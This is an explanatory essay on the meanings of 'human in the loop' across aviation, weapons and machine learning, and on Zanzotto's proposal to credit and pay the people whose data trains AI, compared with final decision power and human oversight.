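# Human-in-the-loop artificial intelligence: final decision power and credit for the data behind AI decisions

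## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

A machine has a human in the loop when a person takes part in its work by supplying data, deciding, approving or correcting. The phrase is older than most of the artificial intelligence (AI) it now describes, and its meaning varies by field. In aviation and in debates about weapons, the person is there to stop something going wrong, while in machine learning the person is often there to provide examples for the system to learn from.

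### From data to decision

Most current AI is based on machine learning, in which programmers collect examples, called training data, instead of writing out the rules for the system's decisions. They then run a procedure that adjusts the numbers in a mathematical function until its outputs fit the examples. The adjusted function, called the model, can produce outputs for cases that were not among the examples.

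Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. It starts with records that show past customers' income, debts, and time in their job, and whether they paid the money back. Those customers produced the data through their ordinary financial activity, and probably few of them were thinking of a future model. They are still knowledge producers, meaning people whose work or everyday activity produces data that a machine learns from.

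Next, the bank's data scientists choose which facts about a customer to use, what counts as a default and what kind of model to train. *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that scientists spend about 80 per cent of their time processing data rather than building models.

Each training example also needs a label, the right answer that the model should learn to give. For loans, the lender gets the label by waiting to see whether the borrower repays. For many other tasks, a person has to supply it, for example by marking a scan as showing a tumour or a message as junk. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (Kashima, Oyama et al., 2022) describes how organisations obtain such answers from large numbers of people. Some hire crowd workers through platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. On many of these platforms, the person who set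 the task reviews the results and may refuse to pay for them. A common quality check is to mix in questions whose answers are already known. Other people do this kind of work without being hired. reCAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated visitors, hid recognition tasks that were difficult for software, so visitors who passed it had also done a small piece of work for somebody else.

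Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, which everyday speech treats as the same. Once the bank's model is running, it might predict a 12 per cent chance that an applicant will default. A cut-off turns that prediction into a recommendation to refuse. A person or a piece of software then makes the decision, and the bank executes it by sending the letter.

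People can re-enter the process at several of these points. A loan officer can approve or reject each application after the software makes its recommendation. A supervisor can let the software decide and override it when something looks wrong. After the letter has gone out, the applicant can ask someone to look at the case again, if the bank has an appeal procedure. Unlike the other two, an appeal happens only if the person affected starts it.

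Actions taken in this process also produce new data for it. Each loan the bank grants eventually adds a repayment record to its files, while a refusal adds none. So an officer who approves and rejects applications also chooses, probably without thinking about it, what the next model will learn from.

### Three histories of one phrase

In control engineering, a loop is a circuit of measurement and correction. A controller compares a system's commanded state with its actual state and uses the difference, called the error, to drive the machinery that will reduce it. An autopilot holding an altitude works this way. *Man in the Loop* (Smith, 1967), a volume of *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems* written for NASA, treats the pilot as literally a component of the circuit. The pilot has his own equation, with one term for reaction delay (normally between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds)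 and another for the lag in nerves and muscles.

Early aircraft needed a human in the loop because they were unstable unless a pilot kept correcting them. Autopilots later took over the stabilising, and the pilot's main role shifted, in Smith's account, to managing the aircraft's systems. By contrast, engineers first designed missile controls with nobody in the loop, and by the 1960s they were removing automation so that a person could take part.

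Smith argued that a pilot in command, as a manager of automatic systems, needs enough information to exercise judgement and adequate means to interrupt or alter any automatic function. He also needs to be watching before he intervenes, because an operator takes time to find the right corrections. Smith put this period of adjustment at as much as 15 to 30 seconds, which can be catastrophic in an emergency. He concluded that if the pilot must follow the loop as closely as though he were essential to it, the designer may as well make him essential, even where an automatic system would have done the job efficiently.

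In military writing, the loop is a sequence of steps that can end in an attack. The *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, a long-range U.S. plan for unmanned aircraft published in 2009, used the term "OODA loop" for observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Its planners expected technology to shorten the whole sequence to micro- or nanoseconds by 2047. Nobody can approve anything at that speed, so the planners expected people to move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", where they would monitor the execution of certain decisions.

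Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sorted robotic weapons by how far a human takes part in their actions and called for a ban on fully autonomous ones, which did not yet exist. By November 2026, Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International was citing growing reports that militaries were testing and deploying them, in a statement in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). A person still switches such a weapon on but may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Governments have argued about rules for more than a decade. Later that November, they gave a group of experts two more years to develop an international instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according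 to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

The debate over weapons is about whether a human must authorise the use of force. The aviation engineers worried more about whether the person could recover a failing system. In both fields, though, the human is a safeguard.

Machine learning researchers use the phrase differently. In their survey, Wu and colleagues say that human-in-the-loop methods aim to train an accurate prediction model at minimum cost by drawing on human knowledge and experience. In a typical cycle, the system picks out a few examples that the model cannot recognise, a person labels them, and the model trains on the new labels. The cycle can then repeat. Because people label only the examples that help the model most, a small number of labels can improve it considerably. The survey's examples include a system for finding outliers in data, whose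 recall (the share of real outliers it catches) rose from 88 to 94 per cent.

The person in this cycle doesn't need any authority. The labeller answers questions that the system selects, and may never learn what the finished model is for. If the model eventually does well enough without further labels, the human in this sense of the phrase has finished the job and can leave. An aviation engineer or an arms campaigner would be unlikely to describe the human's departure as the goal.

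The separate histories have recently converged. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace all of them in the role of someone using an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with some independence. Such agents sometimes stop to ask the user for approval. The user is supposed to prevent unintended harm, as a pilot would, and to authorise consequential actions, as in the weapons debate. The developer can also use the exchange to train the next model. A click on "approve" can therefore be both a safety check and training data, though the user may be aware only of the safety check.

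### In, on and over the loop

"In the loop" has a narrow sense as well as the broad one. In the narrow sense the machine cannot act until a person gives the word. The South Korean SGR-1, a stationary armed robot that Human Rights Watch described in 2012, was an example. It detected people in the Demilitarized Zone by heat and motion and sent a warning to a command centre, where soldiers decided whether to fire. (An engineering journal reported that the robot also had an automatic mode. A human can be in the loop because of a setting.)

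A person on the loop supervises while the machine acts, and can step in. Airline pilots do this for much of a flight. The automation flies the aircraft and a display shows its state, while the pilots watch for anything it does that they did not intend. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, regards this as the tricky position. A driver in a manual car in city traffic stays in the loop without effort, and the owner of a coffee maker on a timer can stay out of it, asleep. Supervising the coffee maker all night would be harder, because the owner would have almost nothing to do but would still have to notice when to step in.

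"Over the loop" is a less settled term. In its most useful sense, it describes people who decide beforehand where a machine may act and with how much freedom, and who leave the individual cases to it. In the Air Force plan, for example, commanders were to set the level of autonomy by type of mission, and sometimes by phase, much as they set rules of engagement for the people under them. The plan also kept a human monitor who could override the machine, so a system can have one person over the loop and another on it.

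The borders between these positions depend a good deal on how much time the human has to act. The American C-RAM system shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. According to one US Army publication, a human operator certified each target, but Peter W. Singer, a specialist in robotic warfare quoted by Human Rights Watch, said the operator had only a veto and half a second to use it. Human Rights Watch (2013) counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a human was technically on the loop but could supervise so little that he or she was effectively out of it. The same briefing compared its terms with those of a 2012 US directive, which called on-the-loop weapons "human-supervised" but still classed them as autonomous. Readers therefore learn little from a label such as "human on the loop" unless they also know how long the human has, what the human can see, and what happens if the human does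 nothing.

### What an explanation can explain

Anyone who approves, overrides or contests a machine's decision will want some explanation of it. Explainability is the extent to which people can understand how a system arrived at its output. Trained models are hard to explain because they consist of a great many numbers, not stated reasons. Kashima and colleagues describe explainable AI as techniques that help people understand the decisions of such systems, which are often "black boxes".

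One might want to understand two quite different things. The first is why the model reached its result in a particular case. The applicant whom the bank refused, for example, may ask why the model scored her as it did. A good answer would point to features of her own application and what would have had to be different about them. It might be that her debts were high for her income, and that with smaller debts the model would have recommended approval.

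She might instead ask whose data the decision is based on. The answer would be the past borrowers whose records led the model to treat debts like hers as a bad sign. Testing this means varying the training data to see whether the recommendation would have changed if the bank had trained the model without those borrowers' records.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. The bank may know that debts weighed most heavily against her without knowing which former customers' histories gave debts that weight. A list of those customers would not tell her what to change before she applied again. Good record-keeping can partly answer the second question. Darapaneni and colleagues want organisations to keep an auditable chain from source data to decision, action and effect. Such a chain can show that a borrower's record was used in training, but not, by itself, how much that record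 counted in a particular refusal. Training data attribution methods try to estimate that influence.

The two questions correspond to two ways of keeping people involved in machine decisions, which the Italian computer scientist Fabio Massimo Zanzotto discussed together in a 2017 proposal. One is to give someone final decision power, the authority to accept, change or reject what a machine proposes before it takes effect. At the bank, a loan officer would have this authority over the model's decision on each applicant. The other is to give credit for data, which means recognizing, and possibly paying, the people whose data the decision draws on, such as the bank's earlier borrowers.

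## What did the human-in-the-loop AI proposal argue?

Zanzotto, who works on language and machine learning at the University of Rome Tor Vergata, put his proposal online in October 2017. He retold it for Italian readers in April 2018 and published a revised version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in February 2019. The paper is an opinion piece of about ten pages, with no experiment or working system. It is about who teaches machines and who gets paid for teaching them.

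### Who teaches the machine?

*Human-in-the-loop Artificial Intelligence* (Zanzotto, 2017) starts with two ways to get a machine to do something new. One is programming, in which a person who has mastered a programming language writes unambiguous instructions and the machine follows them. The programmer is clearly the teacher and the machine the learner, so an employer knows whom to pay.

The other is machine learning, or "autonomous learning" as he calls it, which researchers turned to because programming cannot solve every task. Zanzotto thinks programming taught machines advanced skills before basic ones, which left them very good at complex intellectual problems but poor at simple everyday ones. A learning machine works from experience instead, and the programmers choose only the type of model and the training examples.

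Zanzotto (2019), in *Viewpoint*, argues that a machine's knowledge comes from the people who produce the examples it learns from. They include people who translate, teach or deal with customers, and who leave data behind by doing their jobs, as well as anyone who answers an email or posts an opinion of a hotel. Because these people don't know that they are teaching the machine, they ask for nothing, and the machine seems to have done the whole job by itself.

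Zanzotto expected AI to shrink the job market before new kinds of jobs appeared, so people whose work provides training data might lose their jobs to AI. For example, a translator who did her job well might be helping to train the system that replaced her.

Zanzotto (2018), in *L'Intelligenza Artificiale*, distinguishes training AI models from the way people have always learned from each other's work without paying. Society accepted the apprentice who "stole" a craft from the artisan, he writes, because there was only one apprentice and nobody could copy him without limit. A company can run as many copies of a trained model as it likes, so knowledge taken in once can go on earning money indefinitely, mostly for shareholders and managers.

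Zanzotto concludes that whenever a machine makes a profit from an interaction, part of the money should go to whoever produced the knowledge behind it. Suppose a telephone company's call-centre agent talks a customer through an unusual billing error, and the company trains a chatbot on the transcript, along with thousands of others. Two years later the chatbot settles a similar complaint and the company makes money from it. Under HitAI, the company would establish that the agent's transcript had contributed to the chatbot's answer and pay her a share. It would pay her again the next time the transcript contributed, presumably even if the chatbot had since replaced her.

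Per-decision repayment is the core of the proposal. Zanzotto also claims it would give people a reason to handle difficult cases well, and he offers it as an alternative to a universal basic income.

### The passage on explanation

Zanzotto distinguishes the last word from credit for data in a single paragraph on explainable machine learning, which he carried over almost word for word from 2017 to 2019. He first gives a familiar reason for wanting explanations, which is that nobody should trust a machine blindly in fields such as medicine, where the final decisions can affect people deeply. He then writes that explanations can keep humans in the loop by "giving the last word to humans" and by "explaining what data sources are responsible for the final decision".

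Zanzotto says that giving humans the final decision leaves it with very specialised professionals who use machines as advisers. A doctor reading a program's diagnosis would be an example. He calls this arrangement a clear case of human-in-the-loop AI, and his one reservation is that it covers only highly specialised knowledge workers in some areas.

He calls tracing the data sources "fairly more important", an odd phrase that could mean anything from "somewhat" to "far" more important. His reason is that machines constantly use knowledge extracted from data. If the data behind a decision can be traced, the people who produced them can get credit. Since everyone produces data, tracing may become a way to keep everybody in the loop.

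Zanzotto ranks tracing above the final say because far more people produce data than ever get to approve a machine's output. He doesn't argue that tracing makes decisions safer or more accurate, or that doctors use their final say badly. The difference in numbers is surely real, but it makes tracing more important only if the number of people involved is what matters. A patient would probably rather have one competent doctor who can reject a wrong diagnosis than a complete list of the earlier patients whose records led to it.

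The proposal's claim that only specialists make the final decision is outdated. AI agents that stop for approval ask ordinary users, who need no training to click "yes" or "no".

Zanzotto also expects a lot from explanation in this paragraph. An explanation can help a doctor make a good final decision, but her authority to make it comes from the hospital's rules, and she would have it even without an explanation. Similarly, tracing can identify the people whose data contributed to a decision without anyone crediting or paying them. Zanzotto mentions only credit here and discusses payment, and the obstacles to it, in the next part of the article.

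### Forcing companies to share, and keeping track of owners

Zanzotto calls one set of obstacles the political challenge. Companies would have to share their income from AI with the people who produced the data, and he admits that persuading them may be impossible. He argues that if the gains never reach these people, the whole market will eventually collapse and the companies will lose too. He concedes that this may not persuade a chief executive focused on the short term. In that case, he writes, society has to force companies to share, and it could begin by protecting personal data better.

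Zanzotto suggests two mechanisms, both with government backing. One is to extend copyright to what he calls unaware knowledge production. Copyright gives the maker of a text or picture some control over its use, and the extension would have to give a call-centre agent something similar for the way she handles complaints. He leaves open what she would own, for how long, and whether her employer could own it instead. He expects this route to be very slow because the law would have to change nationally and then internationally.

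The other mechanism is an "ownership-aware file system". A file system is the software that stores and retrieves a computer's files. Zanzotto's version would accept or release data only if someone had specified the owner, so a company using it could not train an AI system on ownerless transcripts. He thinks this could spread faster than a new law, through local government grants or movements such as MyData, which campaigns for people's control over their personal data. In the Italian article, he compares it with file systems that encrypt data, which had recently become widespread, and hopes users would demand this one just as insistently.

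A company that profits from ownerless data has no obvious reason to install such a system. Users could refuse to hand over data in any other form, but that would not affect the data companies already hold.

The infrastructural challenge is to keep track of ownership through the whole "knowledge life cycle", from when someone produces data to when a decision draws on it. Somebody has to record every interaction and assign it to a specific individual. This requires models whose decisions engineers can trace back to particular examples. Zanzotto thinks some kinds of model already allow this. He considers it a promising field of research for neural networks, the kind behind most current AI, though it may seem impossible for them.

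Repayment also requires a reliable way to identify people, because the company must know whom to pay. But Zanzotto also wants data to circulate without revealing their owners, and notes that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires this too. He proposes combining digital identity protocols, which establish who someone is, with encryption and blockchains (shared records that no single party controls), which would protect the owners' privacy. He gives no design for the combination. In 2017 he had warned that privacy could become "an overwhelming legal issue".

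### What changed between the versions

The later version is more cautious about the future and asks for more in the way of a remedy.

| | October 2017 (HIT-AI) | February 2019 (HitAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment | It will happen | It may happen |
| Who is in the loop | Programming keeps humans in the loop | Programming keeps humans in the loop; every AI system also has humans in the loop |
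| Crowd workers | No mention of them | They sell knowledge "for peanuts" |
| How to get to repayment | Invest in six technologies and legal topics | Meet the political and infrastructural challenges, by compelling companies if necessary |
| Tracing decisions to data | A task for explainable AI | A research goal of its own, which may share techniques with explainable AI |

The language also became milder. Zanzotto described workers as digging their own graves in 2017, but only as shooting themselves in the foot by 2019. Extended copyright was already the last of the six items on the 2017 list. He had worked out most of the new practical part by April 2018, since the Italian article already contains both challenges and the ownership-aware file system.

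The second row of the table matters most to the argument. In 2017 Zanzotto praised programming for keeping humans in the loop and contrasted it with machine learning, a contrast that suggests machine learning leaves them out. In the Italian article he started from the assumption that every AI system exploits human knowledge. By 2019 this had become the claim that every AI system "has humans in the loop", which is different from exploiting their knowledge and much more contestable.

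### Is a source of data in the loop?

Some ordinary uses of the phrase support him. When he was first writing, *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) described a human-in-the-loop system as an automated process that an operator supervises and maintains, stepping in to handle exceptions. Yet the same paper counted workers who label training data as a simple form of human-in-the-loop machine learning. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) defines the term as a set of human oversight mechanisms that can operate at stages including data collection. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop* (2024), the typical human in the loop is a labelling "oracle" or a source of expert knowledge, who supplies labels where the model is uncertain.

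People can be in the loop by supplying data, as when they answer a question generated by an AI system and their answer goes back into it. These people know they are supplying data. A guest who reviewed a hotel in 2015, by contrast, was writing for other travellers. If a company later trained a model on her review, no one asked her for it, and she will probably never find out.

According to the project's undated web page, ordinary human-in-the-loop research aims to put people into AI systems by giving them a way to control what the systems do, whereas HitAI starts by assuming that people are already in every system.

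That assumption causes a problem for Zanzotto's own argument. If every AI system has humans in the loop, the phrase can't separate fair systems from unfair ones. A chatbot has the call-centre agent in its loop whether or not its owner pays her. In the same article, Zanzotto calls programming fair because it keeps humans in the loop, but under this assumption all AI does so. He is probably using the phrase both for people taking part in AI, which they always do, and for people taking part on fair terms, which requires that someone recognise and pay them.

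A control engineer's loop might offer a way to repair this. In such a loop, a system's output comes back and affects what happens next, whereas the hotel guest submits her review and gets nothing back. On this reading, regular payments would close the loop, and she might write more careful reviews. She would have an income from the machine's decisions but still no power to stop one. By this standard, the people whose data is behind today's models are still outside the loop.

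### Does pay make programming fair?

Zanzotto's case against machine learning relies on a comparison with programming, which he calls a fair paradigm because the machine's teachers, the programmers, can get paid. But programmers usually get a salary or a fee for the time they spend writing software, not a payment each time it makes a profit. The software may then earn money for its owner for years, as a trained model does.

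If a single payment is fair to the programmer, then it should also be fair to the call-centre agent who supplies transcripts, and repaying the agent for every decision would give her a better deal than the programmer gets. If years of later profit make a single payment unfair, then the programmer is paid unfairly too. Zanzotto could answer that the programmer negotiated her pay knowing what she was making, while the agent never had the chance. That is a good answer, but it bases fairness on consent and bargaining, so it supports asking people before using their data and letting them name a price at least as well as it supports repayment for every decision.

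Programmers also teach machines things they learned from others. Someone who writes a program for filling in tax returns has to learn the rules and the usual exceptions from somewhere, often from an accountant. So unpaid knowledge can also enter a machine through programming, though there is less of it and its source is clearer.

Some of the people who teach machines are paid. Zanzotto wrote in 2019 that nobody gets paid while machines are learning, but a page earlier he had mentioned people who sell their knowledge "for peanuts" on platforms such as Mechanical Turk. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which draws on research projects that ran between 2017 and 2023, calls such data workers the bulk of the workforce behind today's AI. Their work is extremely fragmented, and with few exceptions they are paid per task. AI companies tend to regard the tasks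 as peripheral and commonly outsource them through platforms and chains of subcontractors. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) used a questionnaire to document working conditions and found patterns of insecure work across companies and countries. It calls for better conditions and more recognition, which these workers evidently lack even though they are paid.

Both studies count against the idea that payment alone makes an arrangement fair. Zanzotto seems to have noticed the problem. In 2017 he complained that machines take knowledge "without paying", and in 2019 that they take it "without paying what it is worth". The second complaint is more defensible, but it requires an account of what a piece of knowledge is worth, which he doesn't give.

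### From a trace to a payment

In 2017 Zanzotto wrote that once a model can trace a decision back to the original training examples, it is clear who should get a share of the profit. A good trace would show whose data mattered, but turning that into a payment would require several further rules.

Someone would have to set the size of the share, because even a perfect trace of the data behind an answer doesn't determine it. Zanzotto writes of returning "part of the revenues" in one place and "a large part of this profit" in another, and these can be very different amounts. Suppose the chatbot's conversation brings in €1 and costs 80 cents to provide, and the trace assigns 5 per cent of the answer to the agent's transcript. She gets half a cent if knowledge producers together receive a tenth of revenue, three quarters of a cent if they receive three quarters of the profit, and nothing if the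 law entitles them to nothing.

The proposal also needs a rule for deciding who owns knowledge. The customer produced half of the transcript by explaining his problem, and the telephone company may say that it paid for the agent's half through her wages. Zanzotto writes of the "legitimate owners" of knowledge as though they were already known, but an ownership-aware file system can only store the name that somebody enters.

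When a bank uses a model to refuse loans, the model treats large debts as a risk partly because past customers who had them failed to repay. If a refusal saves the bank money, the defaulters' records contributed to that saving. Paying the people behind those records would mean sending money to some who may still owe the bank. Perhaps that is right, since their records are useful whatever they did. Tracing which data influenced a decision can't determine which contributions deserve payment, so anyone who disagrees will need a separate rule for that.

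Zanzotto saw part of this gap. He includes a political challenge because he expects companies to keep the money even when they could work out whom to pay. He says less about whether the payments would reach the people he is most worried about. Repayment goes to those whose past data a machine uses, in proportion to how much it uses. A young translator who has published nothing may lose her prospects to a machine and receive nothing from it, while an established colleague who is about to retire is paid for thirty years of translations. That may be a fair reward for contribution, but Zanzotto introduces repayment as support for people looking for work, and it would miss many of those who need that support.

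### After 2019

Zanzotto has continued to raise the issue of repayment. In *Human-centered AI*, for a 2022–23 doctoral course, he listed the roles and remuneration of programmers and knowledge producers as a topic and assigned the 2019 article as reading. His research group, Human Centric ART, still lists "repaying all the actors producing knowledge" among its aims. Another aim is a more reasonable balance between deductive and inductive teaching, which presumably means teaching machines by rules and by examples.

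The research that the group lists under these aims is technical and covers accountability for what models infer, explanations that people can act on, and the use of prior knowledge in neural networks. Any of these might help with tracing, but none is about setting prices, settling ownership or getting companies to pay. In *MeMo*, Zanzotto, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2025) similarly present a language model that memorises texts explicitly, which they recommend for transparency and editing. The group has continued to work on problems close to the infrastructural challenge, but the political challenge is largely unchanged since Zanzotto's proposal.

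Other researchers sometimes cite Zanzotto's article for points unrelated to repayment. *Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought* (2023), which is about people helping language models with problems such as mathematics, cites it for the point that someone must step in when a machine can't solve a problem, or when cost or security requires it. The paper also cites it for systems that retrain on human labels and feedback. A survey article on human–computer interaction from the same year cites it for keeping people inside an AI system so that they can adjust the input when the system's confidence is low. Zanzotto's article has no method for stepping in when a machine is unsure. Two papers are too few to show how readers in general have used the article.

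The title may have contributed to this, because a researcher who needs a reference for "human-in-the-loop" will easily find an article called *Human-in-the-loop Artificial Intelligence*. Most people in the field don't expect the phrase to refer to paying hotel reviewers. A 2026 systematic review with the same main title is about integrating human judgement into the decisions of AI systems.

Sarkar (2023) also raises the problem of missing credit in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, objecting to describing AI as a collaborator because the word takes credit for the machine's "labour" away from the humans behind it. Sarkar places this in a long history of appropriated labour that has hurt workers in the Global South, and proposes calling AI a tool or an instrument instead. Changing the term would be far easier than arranging per-decision repayment, but the call-centre agent would still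 receive no money.

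## How does credit for data differ from final decision power and conventional oversight?

Zanzotto uses "in the loop" to describe both a radiologist who signs off a machine's reading of a scan and a colleague whose old readings helped train the machine. The radiologist can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient. Her colleague, who may have retired years ago, will probably never hear of the mistake. Credit would give him recognition, and perhaps money, but no way to intervene.

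Conventional human oversight, by contrast, means monitoring, checking, stopping or overriding an AI system to prevent harm or error. Mitchell and colleagues define it in much the same way.

| | Final decision power | Human oversight | Credit for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is involved | The professional or user deciding the case | People with the job of watching the system, sometimes including whoever decides the case | Anyone whose data the decision draws on |
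| When | After the machine's proposal, before it takes effect | Before, during and after decisions | They supply data beforehand, often by years; credit comes afterwards |
| Power | Accept, change or reject one result | Correct results, retrain the system, restrict it or shut it down | None over the decision |
| Purpose | A sound decision that someone answers for | Less harm and error | Recognition, and possibly payment |
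| Explanation needed | Why the machine reached this result in this case | The same, plus error patterns across many cases | Whose data contributed, and how much |
| How it fails | The person approves without judging | Nobody notices the problem, or nobody who notices can act | The trace misses people, or finds them and nobody pays |

### Gates, switches and audits

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls a person who is in the loop, in the narrow sense, a gate, and a person on the loop a switch. If the person does nothing, a gate holds the decision up, while a switch lets it go ahead. The two are one step apart on a well-known scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if a human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. If an emergency calls the radiologist away from her desk, the report waits for her at level 5 but goes out at level 6.

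She has final decision power at both levels, since she can reject the result before it takes effect. Baum and Laux reserve the word "oversight" for the work of someone who is prepared for the job and able to monitor the system and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. A person who must click "approve" on every result, and does so without judging, can block results but is not an overseer. One person can hold both roles, but Baum and Laux think this is risky, because somebody who helps to run a process may lose the critical distance needed to oversee it. They suggest that a second, independent person should look at the larger pattern.

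The framework *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) shows how oversight could work for a tool that searches head CT scans for bleeding. A radiologist who notices a wrong result overrides it. Clinical safety officers watch for patterns across many scans, including changes in the tool's performance over time (drift). A committee can limit the tool to certain groups of patients. If the problem is serious, the clinical lead can suspend the tool for the conditions where it goes wrong and report the fault to the vendor.

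Final decision power applies to only one result at a time. A radiologist could override the same mistake a hundred times and still see it again, because someone else decides whether to change the tool. An auditor may get the tool changed, but the reports she audits have already taken effect.

Gaube and colleagues call oversight a deliberate activity, meaning that an organisation has to assign people to it and train them. Producing data needs none of this, and most of Zanzotto's knowledge producers don't know they are doing it, so people can earn credit without intending to.

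Credit for data would also depend on profit rather than risk. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), advises organisations to match oversight to risk, with lighter arrangements when the risk is low. Zanzotto wants companies to repay contributors for any interaction that makes a profit, so a hotel recommendation would trigger a payment just as a brain scan would.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list reasons to want a human decision besides preventing error, including justification, dignity and accountability. For example, a patient may want a person to take responsibility for her diagnosis even when the machine is right. Credit for data addresses a different complaint, from people who did part of the work and got nothing for it.

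### One scan reader, four arrangements

Suppose a hospital uses a model trained on 50,000 head scans, each paired with the radiologist's original report. A man comes in after a fall, and his scan shows a small, faint bleed, but the model reports none. It learned this mistake from several radiologists who had marked similar bleeds as normal years earlier.

The hospital might run the reader with neither a sign-off nor credit. The report then goes unchecked to the emergency doctor, who may doubt it if the man becomes drowsy. An audit may also find the error later. The hospital answers for the harm, perhaps together with the vendor. These two also take most of the gains, since the hospital saves radiologists' time and the vendor collects its fee. Patients benefit from quick results when they are right. The radiologists and patients who supplied the training data receive nothing for it.

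If the hospital adds a sign-off, the radiologist on duty can look at the scan, see the bleed and change the report. She can also miss it, and experiments are needed to find out how often reviewers catch such errors. She now answers for the result along with the hospital, which gives her a reason to prevent mistakes. In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Iyad Rahwan describes this accountability as one of two main functions of a human in the loop, the other being to spot and correct misbehaviour.

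The radiologist also needs the means to prevent harm. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm can make them scapegoats for the organisation. A radiologist with ten seconds per scan would be in that position. With enough time, she has a real chance of noticing the man's bleed, but the earlier radiologists still get nothing for their data.

Suppose the hospital replaces the sign-off with credit. For each reading, it traces the training scans that influenced the result most and pays a small sum to the radiologists who interpreted them and the patients they show. Dozens of people may share the income from the man's scan, and a contributor might learn of the reading from a payment statement. None of them sees the scan, so crediting them makes the man no safer. They can't stop the error, and it would be unreasonable to hold them responsible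 for it.

The hospital could still advertise that its reader has humans in the loop. *Humanwashing* (2026) describes this assurance as one of developers' most popular answers to concerns about AI decisions, and argues that people increasingly confuse a loop that only carries information or feedback with a process that controls or decides. Crediting people for data without giving them control could add to the confusion, because the hospital could name many real people who contributed.

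With both a sign-off and credit, the radiologist on duty can stop the error, she and the hospital are responsible for it, and the contributors share the gains. This is probably the best of the four arrangements, though it costs the hospital more, but combining sign-off and credit creates a problem that neither has alone. If she rejects the machine's reading, the hospital must decide whether to pay for a reading it didn't use. If it doesn't pay, the contributors earn money only when she approves. She may be one of them, if the hospital trained the machine on its own archive, and then she earns a little each time she agrees with it. That financial incentive is a flaw in the review, even though the sum might be too small to sway anyone.

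### When tracing helps and when payment gets in the way

Tracing can improve the sign-off. If the radiologist can see which training scans contributed to "no bleed", she may find that they all came from an outdated scanner, or that several belong to patients who returned days later with a confirmed bleed. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop*, by Sriraam Natarajan and colleagues, includes the credibility of the data sources among the questions developers should settle before deploying a system to support a human decision-maker. If the man later complained, he could use the same trace as evidence that the reader had learned from faulty examples.

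The radiologist and the hospital's accounts office would need different information from the trace, though. She needs to know what kind of scan it was and whether the old report was right, but doesn't need names, while the accounts office needs to know only whom to pay and how much. So the hospital could build an excellent trace for her and never pay anyone, or pay everyone from a trace that no reviewer sees.

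Repaying people for their data causes trouble when the decision is harmful, because Zanzotto's rule ties repayment to profit, whether or not the machine was correct. The hospital charges for the man's scan whatever the finding, so part of that money goes to the radiologists who once marked faint bleeds as normal. They might receive more than colleagues who read such scans correctly, since their mistakes had more influence on this result. Repayment here rewards carelessness, although Zanzotto expected repaying people for each decision to encourage careful work on difficult and odd cases.

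The hospital could refuse to pay for harmful decisions. Somebody would then have to establish which decisions were harmful, sometimes months afterwards, so credit would depend on good oversight. The hospital could also make contributors share the losses as well as the profits. Few people would accept liability for a patient they never saw because of a scan they read ten years ago. Sharing losses would also repeat the fault that Gaube and colleagues find in bad oversight, because contributors would have responsibility but no power to prevent the harm.

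Contributors who came to rely on the payments would lose income whenever the clinical lead suspended the reader. This would give a large group of people a reason to want a faulty system kept running, though how much this matters depends on the size of the payments.

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that rewards people for making a system safer. They earn "Participation Credits" for contributions of continuing value, such as detecting regressions, where a new version does worse than the old one. In the hospital, this might mean paying a retired radiologist for noticing that the latest update misses faint bleeds. The ledger has separate "Capability Vouchers" for rights that communities can enforce through verifiable records and tests. Separating the two makes sense because paying someone for finding a fault doesn't oblige anyone to fix it. The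 paper lists coercion, gaming and inequity as risks of paying for oversight.

### Consent and withdrawal

Contributors might want a say in whether anyone uses their data at all. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), a study of how creative workers would like AI governance to meet their needs, treats consent, credit and compensation as three separate matters. One can occur without the others. A patient may consent to a hospital training a model on her scans without wanting credit or compensation, while a radiologist may be credited as a contributor to a product he would never have agreed to support.

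Consent gives contributors more power than credit does, because they can keep their data out of the system by refusing. But this power affects a particular decision only indirectly, through the training data. If one former patient withdraws her scan today, the man with the bleed will get the same report this evening. Even if the hospital retrains the reader without her scan, the change will probably be too small to notice. A large group withholding its data together might put pressure on a company.

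Withdrawal also tends to come too late. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) gives the example of TRANSFER, a creative archive whose members can withdraw their work from the archive but not from a model trained on it. Similarly, a hospital can delete a scan from its archive, but this does not change the numbers inside the scan reader already trained on it.

*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes how to get round this by assembling a system from separate models that different people contribute. Because the models never merge into one large model, a contributor can limit hers to certain uses or withdraw it, and the developers can reassemble the system without it. This gives her real leverage, but the paper emphasises that it does not implement collective governance. A contributor who dislikes one use of the system can remove her model, but she can't outvote the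 people who want that use to continue.

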